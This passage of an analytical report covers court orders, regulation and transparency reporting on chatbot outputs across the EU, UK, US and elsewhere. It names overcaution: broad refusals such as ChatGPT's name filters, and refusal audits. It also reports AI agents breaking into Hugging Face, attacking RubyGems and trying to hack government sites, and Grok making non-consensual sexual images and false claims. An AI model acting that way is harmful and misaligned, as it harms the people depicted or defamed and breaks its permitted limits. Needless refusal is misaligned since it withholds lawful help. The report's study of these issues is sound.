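The Commission did not order X to change anything in the meantime. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, it saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to get the problem under control. The €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not Grok.

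By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision on Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the case a test of whether the Act's risk duties have any practical effect. None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that X interpreted its duty to protect minors mainly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which leaves out children who appear in other people's pictures.

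X could reply that Grok belongs to a different company, xAI, and was never part of the service X had to assess. Vergnolle argues that Grok comes in three variants, each of which is either part of X's own service or a "related system", which the Act requires platforms to include. This seems clearly right for the account that posts in public threads and for the chatbot inside the X app. It is less obvious for Grok's own website, which people can use without opening X. If the Commission accepts that the website is included, it can use X's obligations to regulate a product that British law did not cover. Otherwise, a company could keep a risky chatbot out of its reports by running it on a separate site.

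The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI tools that undress people since the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones, which is a fair criticism in the case of Grok on X. But the Digital Services Act offers little against a small undressing app with no sharing function and a few hundred thousand users, whereas the AI Act applies to the tool itself, however its images are shared.

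### Court orders against developers

People harmed by a chatbot's answer can also sue the developer, and the court does not then need to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a German campaign organisation funded by donations, after Grok stated on X that Campact received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for what appeared on Grok's account and prohibited the company from repeating the statement.

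Unlike the Turkish orders against Grok's posts, the injunction prohibits a statement wherever it appears. German courts usually read such a prohibition to cover rewordings with the same core meaning. Nobody monitors Grok's answers for the court, so Campact has to find a repetition and apply for a penalty of up to €250,000 per violation. The court must then decide whether xAI was at fault. A company that has tried hard to stop the claim and failed once in ten thousand answers has a better defence than one that did nothing.

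An Amsterdam court went further in March 2026, in a case against xAI and X brought by Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse. The court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making or spreading images in the Netherlands that undress people without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. Unlike the Hamburg order, which covers one false claim about one organisation, the Dutch order covers all requests of this type, whoever is pictured, so xAI can obey it only by restricting the function. The daily penalty also raises the question of whether one successful prompt by a determined tester puts xAI in breach for that day.

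Both orders came from fast-track proceedings, and fuller proceedings could still reverse them. The Munich Regional Court ruled on the merits in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, but the court held OpenAI liable because simple prompts were enough to get the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal. It is about copyright, but unlike the Hamburg case and Ofcom's investigation, it concerns answers in private chats.

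Italy's data protection authority has the longest record of action against chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of risks to children. It issued a similar order against ChatGPT in March 2023 and another against DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek's owners told it that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing their data, so each order effectively blocked the service, though none banned any particular topic.

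The authority let ChatGPT return at the end of April 2023 after OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a step to confirm the user's age, and forms for objecting to the use of personal data. These changes were easy to verify, but they did not fix the underlying problem of false statements. OpenAI told the authority that it was technically impossible at the time to correct what the model said about a person, and offered to erase the information instead. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its earlier conduct, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

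### Equal treatment and the risk of refusing too much

The British government's argument for closing the gap is a good one for some harms. A person who gets instructions for suicide from a chatbot is in the same danger whether or not the model consulted a website first, and the danger is worse because no friend or moderator will see the private conversation. A user can also take a fake nude image of a real woman from a private chat and send it to others in seconds, so it makes little sense for a company's duty to depend on whether its product has a sharing feature.

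The argument is weaker for offences that depend on an audience. The law punishes incitement to hatred because it may move other people to act, and defamation because it lowers someone in other people's eyes. A private answer to one user, who may well be trying to understand a racist slogan, causes much less of this harm than a post that thousands read. Regulations under section 216A that covered illegal content "of all kinds", as the section permits, would treat these cases alike. Limiting the first regulations to child sexual abuse, intimate images and the encouragement of suicide would address most of the concerns the government has described.

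The main objection to general duties is that providers will refuse lawful requests as a precaution. A chatbot might refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, or to write a novelist a scene in which a character plans an overdose, because refusing avoids the risk of giving a forbidden answer. Fines on the Act's scale would strengthen the incentive to refuse. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, adds that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he already finds too prescriptive.

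Some evidence supports the objection. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Guido Scorza, a member of the board of the Italian data protection authority. The filters stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim about Hood, but also from saying anything true about either man or anyone who shared their names. A handful of individual complaints led to these filters, and a duty to prevent a whole category of content would give providers a stronger reason to filter this broadly.

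The duties are not necessarily a mistake, because their effect depends a good deal on what the regulator measures. Ofcom's researchers could include lawful questions about suicide, sex and extremism in the same audits in which they try to obtain illegal material, and publish both failure rates. China's national standard already sets a 5% cap on refusals of questions that a model ought to answer, though for very different purposes. Section 216A would also let the government extend to chatbots the Act's existing duties on complaints and freedom of expression. Those duties were written for people whose posts are removed, so they would need rewording before a chatbot user could use them to complain about being refused an answer.

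## American objections to refusals and to foreign orders

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI are all American companies. The US Constitution stops American officials from ordering most of the refusals that foreign regulators have asked for. Since 2025, American officials have also attacked chatbots for political slant and warned technology companies not to censor Americans to please foreign governments. A developer can therefore face a foreign regulator that wants a subject suppressed and a home government that objects. The American position is inconsistent, though, because several states now restrict chatbots too.

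### Limits on orders against speech

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid unless the government shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They are even more suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it is published. A few categories of speech get little or no protection, including incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and child sexual abuse material.

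Turkey's Article 8/A, which lets a judge remove a claim about a deputy minister's relative in the name of public order, would fail this test. Brazil's ban on recommending candidates would also fail if it applied to people. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court threw out the prosecution of a newspaper editor who published an election-day editorial urging people to vote a certain way.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the First Amendment also bars officials from coercing private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. The case concerned a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. American officials who sent takedown notices like India's, which threaten a platform's legal protection, would invite a lawsuit on this ground.

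The First Amendment binds only the government, so a user has no constitutional right to an answer from ChatGPT. OpenAI may even have a constitutional right to refuse. That argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws meant to stop large social networks from removing or demoting posts for political reasons. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts go into a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to create its own version of ideological balance.

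The comparison with refusals works well when a company has decided what its model should decline and trained it accordingly, but less well when the model declines something nobody at the company considered. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in a separate opinion, asking whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and leave the tool to determine what is hateful.

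### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her teenage son killed himself. He had used the company's app to talk to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars such claims, as it has barred similar ones against other media for decades. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the lawsuit proceed on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

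The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) correctly added "at least for now". She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so the First Amendment remained available as a defence. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge declines to dismiss a case. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, which ended the chance of an appeal ruling.

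Two days before the Garcia ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters lost partly because he could not show the degree of fault that defamation law requires. The Supreme Court derived that requirement from the First Amendment, so OpenAI benefited from the amendment even though no court had settled whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

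No court has yet given a final, binding answer. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a federal case over the shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated technology companies' decisions to block other people's speech as protected, but not their decisions to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a very critical commentary. If courts applied this distinction to chatbots, a company's refusals might be better protected than its answers.

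The most direct challenge to a required refusal concerns a Minnesota law, in force since 1 August 2026, against AI tools that add realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content and is too broad. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the district court denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. A month later, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

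The temporary block does not settle whether the law is valid. The block is still awkward for regulators abroad, because xAI promised Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines safeguards against such pictures and is now arguing that an American state cannot impose a ban. The two positions are compatible, since a company can restrict its product voluntarily and still object to a statute, particularly one that may also cover lawful pictures.

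#### The case for and against protection

Barthold (2026), then a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a chatbot's output is speech and not conduct. Barthold thinks treating it as conduct would be clearly worse because the government could then decide which answers a model may give. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a possible example, a law that would let chatbots give only answers that recognise two genders.

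The strongest argument against full protection is that it could defeat lawsuits like Garcia's before anyone has examined how the company designed its product. Film studios and novelists enjoy broad protection, but a film does not hold a private conversation with one unhappy teenager for months. The opposite risk is that lawsuits multiply. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), published on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the Garcia ruling would encourage more lawsuits and thought they might eventually destroy the AI industry.

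Courts can probably address both concerns by focusing on the listener. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a law that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would violate users' rights even if a model has none. A claim that a company carelessly built a product that encourages a child to kill himself would be easier to separate from any particular idea, and Conway let the design claims proceed on roughly that basis.

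### Pressure against slant and refusals

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The order allows federal agencies to buy a large language model only if it answers factual questions truthfully and is ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that the developer has not intentionally built partisan judgements into the model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

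The order relies on the government's power as a customer. A contract must let the agency charge the supplier for the cost of removing a model if the supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem. The order does not apply to the chatbots that companies offer the public, and probably could not, because *Moody* rules out laws that impose political balance on private speech. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

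The practical result has been modest. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Suppliers can meet much of the requirement with documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. The order doesn't forbid refusals themselves, so a supplier that openly states which requests its model declines should be able to comply. In March 2026 the government's purchasing agency circulated a stricter draft contract clause, which would have barred AI systems sold to agencies from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

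On 9 July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about answers from the public versions of their chatbots. Six chatbots had been asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one declined to answer. Bailey called such answers misleading and demanded internal records on how the companies select or suppress material in their models' answers. He cited Missouri's consumer protection law, which bans deceptive business practices, and questioned whether the companies still deserved the protection of Section 230, the federal safe harbour for online services.

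Both the deception claim and the threat to remove Section 230 protection were weak. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see how it could deceive a customer the way a false claim about a car's mileage does. Section 230, like the Indian and EU safe harbours, probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model writes, so removing it would probably have changed little for the companies. In May 2025 a federal appeals court had also upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from demanding documents from Media Matters, a press watchdog, because the demand looked like retaliation for its reporting.

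No lawsuit appears to have followed Bailey's letters, and he left for a senior post at the FBI within weeks. But a demand for records is expensive to answer even when the legal theory behind it is weak. To avoid another such letter, a company might make its chatbot refuse to rank presidents at all, even though the government that sent the letters says it opposes refusals.

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 applied the argument to state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deception. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

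### Warnings against obeying foreign governments

On 21 August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. He warned that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act might lead companies to censor Americans, and that a British surveillance law might lead them to weaken encryption. He pointed out that companies like to simplify compliance by applying one policy everywhere, which can extend a foreign rule to users in the United States.

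The letters rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson warned that a company might break the law if it weakened the security it had promised users, or censored Americans, to satisfy a foreign government. The letters are not binding, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case on the censorship theory.

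#### What would create a conflict

Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if one requires what the other forbids. American law more often permits a company to ignore a foreign order than requires it to. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Google asked a Canadian judge to lift the order, but the judge refused because no American law prohibited Google from removing the results.

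The FTC letters suggest that removal can be illegal, depending on who loses access and what the company has told them.

| What the developer does | Position under American law |
|---|---|
| Withholds an answer only from users in Turkey or Brazil | Almost no risk, because Americans still get the answer |
| Applies a foreign restriction to Americans and hides the reason | Deceptive if its public statements lead users to expect otherwise |
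| Applies a foreign restriction to Americans and says so | Possibly unfair, though no court has tested this |
| Declines the same requests everywhere under its own policy | Probably a protected choice under *Moody* |
| Breaks a privacy promise to Americans for a foreign government | Deceptive, and a free-speech defence is unlikely to help |

Suppose a German court orders a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating a claim about a politician. If the developer filters the claim only in Germany, American consumers lose nothing. But if the court makes the order worldwide, as EU law allows, or the developer trains the restriction into the weights it uses in every country, a user in Ohio gets the same refusal. The developer would risk violating Section 5 of the FTC Act if it told that user the refusal was its own safety policy.

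The unfairness theory is less convincing, because a user who dislikes one chatbot's refusals can usually switch to another. The FTC would also have to explain how it can punish a company for declining to publish something when *Moody* protects such choices. Courts have not settled whether the company's reason for the choice matters.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets First Amendment standards. Campact, the German organisation that won an injunction over Grok's false claim about its funding, might therefore struggle to collect a penalty from xAI in the United States. The act does not protect money or staff that a company has in Germany.

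The administration has also acted against people it blames for foreign censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced one of the estimates of Grok's sexualised images. In early 2026 Wyoming legislators took up the GRANITE Act, which would let people sue foreign governments that try to censor them. No federal statute appears to prohibit an American company from obeying a foreign content order in the country that issued it.

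### Florida's request for an order against ChatGPT

Anthropic shut off two new models in June 2026 after the federal government imposed export controls, according to the technology writer Masnick, but the government acted on national security grounds, not because of what the models wrote. The closest thing to a blocking order over a chatbot's behaviour is a request from Florida, which had earlier argued in *Moody* that platforms should remove less content and lost much of that argument.

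Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County, under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses ChatGPT of collecting personal information from children under 13 without checking ages. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but the federal judge sent it back in September because a state consumer claim does not become a federal case merely by resting on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

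On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the lawsuit continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants. OpenAI would have to

- stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
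- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- limit its human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Many of the motion's grounds have little to do with conversations. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, attacked the coding service RubyGems and tried to hack US government websites. Uthmeier's lawyers also use the company's calls for regulation against it, writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The incidents may support the claim that OpenAI overstated its products' safety, but they don't explain why ChatGPT should stop writing "I".

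The five requests have very different chances of success. Courts regularly order companies to stop misleading customers or illegally collecting children's data, and neither order would restrict the ideas in ChatGPT's answers. A ban on first-person language would regulate the wording of every reply, so OpenAI could raise a serious First Amendment objection if ChatGPT's output counts as speech. Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would also stop a 16-year-old from using it for homework. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, which suggests that a state needs strong evidence to justify such a ban. The request about new models would have a Florida county court supervise research done mostly in California.

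The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. If it grants the request, OpenAI could change ChatGPT for the whole country or only for users in Florida, according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026). OpenAI would then face the same problem within the United States that it faces between countries.

Other states already require something close to refusals. Illinois bars AI from providing mental health treatment on its own, and Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental health providers. A chatbot that acts as a therapist could therefore break the law in Illinois but not in a state without such a rule. These laws may survive a challenge more easily than Florida's ban on first-person language, because states have long regulated who may practise a profession. Texas has taken the same route as Florida. In October its attorney general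 sued OpenAI and Altman in state court under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

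## What the counts of government orders and refusals show

Most of the orders described so far became public through court papers, journalists or groups such as Turkey's İFÖD. Companies also publish counts, usually in transparency reports. These counts show fairly well how often governments want a video or a link removed, but very little about how often governments want a model to answer differently.

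### Google, Microsoft and X

Governments and courts sent Google 40,239 requests to remove 604,741 items, such as videos and web addresses, in the first half of 2024, according to Google's *Government requests to remove content*. That was a third fewer requests than a year earlier, but 10% more items. Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site, reports about 25,000 for the first half of 2025, but calls them items in one sentence and requests in the next. They are probably requests, because the site compares them with roughly 1,000 in early 2011, when Google received 950 requests for 8,351 items. If so, the number of requests fell by more than a third in a year.

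In the first half of 2026, Russia sent Google the most content removal requests, followed by South Korea and India, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). India sent 4,006 requests covering 65,091 items, and nearly 72% of the requests came from police forces. Google removed about a third of the items and had too little information to act on another 17,473.

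YouTube accounts for 53% of all government removal requests to Google since 2011, and Web Search for 30%. Google's overview names only one other product, Blogger, and groups the rest together. Maynard, in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, counts 42 products in the detailed data up to mid-2025 and names five, none of them Gemini. A complaint about an AI-written summary at the top of the search results would presumably count under Web Search, where it would look like a complaint about a link. The headline figures therefore can't show whether any government has asked Google to change a model's answers.

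Microsoft received 3,170 government requests to remove content from July to December 2025 and acted on 93% of them, according to its *Government Requests for Content Removal Report*. South Korea sent 2,249 of these, up from 551 a year earlier. Microsoft attributes the rise to requests about intimate images shared without consent and related crimes. Based on Microsoft's figures for late 2024, requests from all other countries together fell from 1,268 to 921. The totals combine requests for all of Microsoft's consumer services. Microsoft gives Bing, Bing Ads, OneDrive and MSN as examples of these services, but not its chatbot, Copilot.

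Japan sent X 46,648 removal requests in the first half of 2024, and X complied with 79% of them, according to The Washington Times (2024). Turkey came second with just over 9,000, and X complied with 68%. Worldwide, X acted on 71% of legal requests, up from 51% in 2021 (Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*). These figures predate the first known order against Grok's posts by more than half a year, and the newer figures X gave the Karnataka High Court cover only India.

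A high total doesn't necessarily mean heavy censorship. Maynard, in *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data*, points out that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the defamation requests because their courts regularly issue such orders. A narrower set of countries accounts for a disproportionate share of the requests over criticism of the government. Stated reasons can also mislead. The Ankara court cited national security when it blocked Grok's insults, so a count by stated reason would group them with real threats.

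### The AI developers' reports

OpenAI received no orders from EU authorities in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a forum for developers and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI counts only binding orders under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, on illegal content, and Article 10, on information about users. In the same year, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. A judgment in a private copyright suit presumably falls outside OpenAI's definition, so the count of zero can still be accurate.

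OpenAI's worldwide figures cover requests for user data. In the first half of 2026 it received 620 requests for account details and similar records, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 in emergencies, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page gives no count of removal demands, although Brazilian electoral judges can send OpenAI such orders through its portal for government requests.

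Anthropic reported two "content requests" for the second half of 2025. These are demands to hand over users' prompts and the model's responses, not demands to remove content. Anthropic has no category for demands to change what its models write.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 36 removal orders under the Digital Services Act for the first half of 2025, all for YouTube and 19 of them from Romania. The report covers Google's five largest services in the EU, which do not include Gemini. Google files a separate EU report for its other online services, according to its *PDF Download Center*. Orders about Gemini would belong in that report if Google treats the chatbot as an intermediary service. xAI's Grok, by contrast, posts publicly on X, so any count of the Turkish orders against those posts would be part of X's totals.

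| Report | Period | Services | Removal demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, worldwide | January–June 2024 | All Google products | 40,239 |
| Google, EU orders | January–June 2025 | Search, Maps, Play, Shopping, YouTube | 36 |
| Microsoft, worldwide | July–December 2025 | Consumer services | 3,170 |
| OpenAI, EU orders | 2025 | ChatGPT and four other services | 0 |
| OpenAI, worldwide | January–June 2026 | Not specified | Not counted |
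| Anthropic, worldwide | July–December 2025 | Not specified | Not counted |

The EU now treats ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and such services must report at least every six months, according to EU rules reproduced in the legal database Lexaris. More frequent reports will not help much if the definition of an order stays the same.

### How a real demand can go uncounted

Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2026. In a footnote, Microsoft gives a legal reason why AI outputs hardly appear in such counts. It argues that Bing's generative features do not generally carry out "content moderation" in the Act's sense, because users do not provide the outputs. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, similar to the argument that a chatbot's provider has no safe harbour for its answers. Under this reading, a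 company can follow the reporting rules and still leave out everything its model declines to write.

Microsoft says Bing may respond to risky prompts by withholding the generated answer, moving the user to another topic or sending the user to ordinary search results. Its report gives no figures for how often this happens, but it records 1,817 appeals in six months over Bing's image and video generators, where Microsoft can suspend users who break its terms.

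Companies also differ in which court orders they count. Google includes orders in which it is the defendant and orders against other people that declare content unlawful, according to Google's *What is a content removal request?*. Microsoft leaves out court orders unless a government body brought the case, so it would not count an injunction against its own chatbot like the one Campact won against xAI in Hamburg.

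Governments sometimes press companies without issuing an order. In March 2025, India's IT ministry was in touch with X about Grok's language but sent no formal notice. Google's count includes some informal letters from agencies, but phone calls and meetings may leave no record to count. The number of formal demands may also be a poor guide to their effect. Malaysia sent X and xAI two notices before it restricted Grok, and the safeguards it demanded in them would apply to every later request for a picture of a real person.

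Companies also follow some rules before receiving any order. A Chinese provider trains its model to refuse certain questions before the regulator registers it, so a fully obedient provider might never receive an order. Brazil's ban on recommending candidates applies to every chatbot without a court order. In both cases, a count of zero orders could mean either that companies comply fully or that they face no restrictions.

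Some government orders go to someone other than the model's developer. A count of removed items would miss Indonesia's block on Grok, for example. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear of an order against a company that runs a copy of it.

Even a demand that reaches the right company may not fit its categories well. Google lists a missing URL as one reason for not acting on a request, and a chatbot's private answer has no URL. An official's request that Gemini stop repeating a claim might therefore be counted under "Not Enough Information". Courts can also forbid a company to reveal that an order exists, which can make the counts too low. Forged court orders, which Google has received from several countries, can make them too high.

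### Refusals as the other measure

Outsiders can test what a model refuses without relying on a company's definitions. The best attempt to do this repeatedly is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues built to run the same test every two weeks and publish the results (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025).

The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories, collected 3,121 passages about them from English Wikipedia and translated these into Chinese. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the passages, giving DeepSeek both the English and Chinese versions. They also ran the same text through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate tool that flags problematic content.

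Encyclopedia text is a good choice because it contains no insults or slogans, so if a model refuses to repeat it, the subject is probably the reason. The researcher also knows exactly what the answer should be, which makes evasion easier to spot. But few people ask a chatbot to copy out an article, and a model that will repeat a passage about a protest may still refuse to explain in its own words why people joined.

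In AI Watchman, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems. Pan and Xu measured 36% for DeepSeek, but they asked only about Chinese politics. Topics censored in China make up less than 5% of those in AI Watchman, so a model could refuse every one of them and still have a low overall rate. The results by category are more informative. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek often refused topics sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems did not. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

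The repeated tests also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. At about the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends abortion drugs by mail. The researchers rightly present these findings as starting points for investigation. The Texas bill concerns people who distribute pills, so it gave OpenAI no obvious reason to stop a model from reproducing encyclopedia text. The system also tracks 52 categories for several models, and refusals in a few of them will probably jump near a relevant news event by chance.

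#### Testing from several countries

A test from one country cannot detect a filter that applies only in another, which limited the Reuters tests of Grok. ITS Rio's audits of Brazil's election rule had no matching tests from a country without such a rule. A better design would ask the same chatbot the same questions on the same day from countries such as Germany, Austria and the United States.

After the German court order against a chatbot's claim about a politician, the chatbot might start declining questions about that claim. If it does so only in Germany and within two weeks of the order, the order is by far the most likely cause. If it does so everywhere, the provider may have changed the weights or its worldwide policy, or may have had some unrelated reason. The test should also include lawful questions on related subjects, such as the politician's voting record.

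The tests would have to use the apps that ordinary people use, because a provider can give its app instructions that don't apply to its programming interface. They would also have to use local internet connections and repeat each question many times. If a chatbot refuses a question one time in ten, a tester who asks it 11 times will see no refusals almost a third of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times is practically certain to see at least one.

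Even a good series of tests can suggest the wrong cause for a model's refusals. Meta AI's refusals in Brazil predated the court's rule, so a test that began the following month would have made Meta's own choice look like an effect of the rule. Published orders with dates would help prevent that mistake, so the two measures are much more useful together.

### What a useful report would contain

A report on demands about a model's behaviour needs different fields from a list of removed links. The table uses an invented case in which a court orders a provider to stop its chatbot from claiming that a mayor took bribes.

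| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who made the demand, and in what form | Regional court, binding order |
| Legal basis | Defamation |
| What the model must not do | Claim that the mayor took bribes |
| Where the provider applied the restriction | Filter on draft answers; weights unchanged |
| Who is affected | Users in the court's country, in all languages |
| Whether the provider's own policy already required it | No |
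| What the user sees | A notice that a court order restricts the answer |
| Start and end | 3 March to 20 June, when an appeal court annulled the order |
| Result of tests | Claim appears in 1 of 500 answers, down from 60; the chatbot refuses 4% of lawful questions about the case, up from none |

Companies already publish several of these details for ordinary content. Google distinguishes ten types of requester, from police forces to politicians acting on their own behalf. For each court order, it generally sends the reported URLs, the country and the date to Lumen, a public archive of removal requests, along with the order itself unless it is confidential. An AI provider could do the same, replacing the URLs with a description of the forbidden answer.

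Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, separates removals under its own policies from removals made solely because a government asked. Of the 171 demands it received in the first half of 2025, it removed content for breaking its policies in 85% and solely because of the demand in 4%. This distinction is probably the most valuable one for AI models, because it is rarely possible to tell from a refusal whether company policy or a government demand caused it.

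Laws that apply without an individual order need their own entries. An entry for Brazil's election rule would give the same details about where the provider applied it and what the tests found. Meta has moved toward this by also counting content that local law requires it to restrict automatically.

Describing a blocking order precisely can repeat the forbidden claim or help people get around the filter. A provider could instead publish the order's category and dates and give the full text to vetted researchers. When the law forbids naming an order, a rough count is still better than none. Anthropic, for example, reports American national security demands in bands, such as 0–99, after a one-year delay.

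## How developers can respond to conflicting national demands

Suppose a court in one country orders a developer to stop its chatbot from claiming that a mayor took bribes. In another country, the same claim is ordinary political reporting, and officials object to companies that apply foreign censorship there. The developer can block the claim everywhere, block it only in the country that issued the order, run a separate version for that country, contest the order, ignore it and risk having its service blocked, or leave the market.

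A company can mix these responses. X deleted some of the Grok posts on the Ankara court's list, geo-blocked the rest, and ignored the later order against Grok's whole account.

### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

The simplest response is to apply the most restrictive country's rule to every user. The developer then needs only one filter or one round of training, and never has to work out where a user is. The court that ordered the blocking gets everything it asked for, except when the model makes mistakes.

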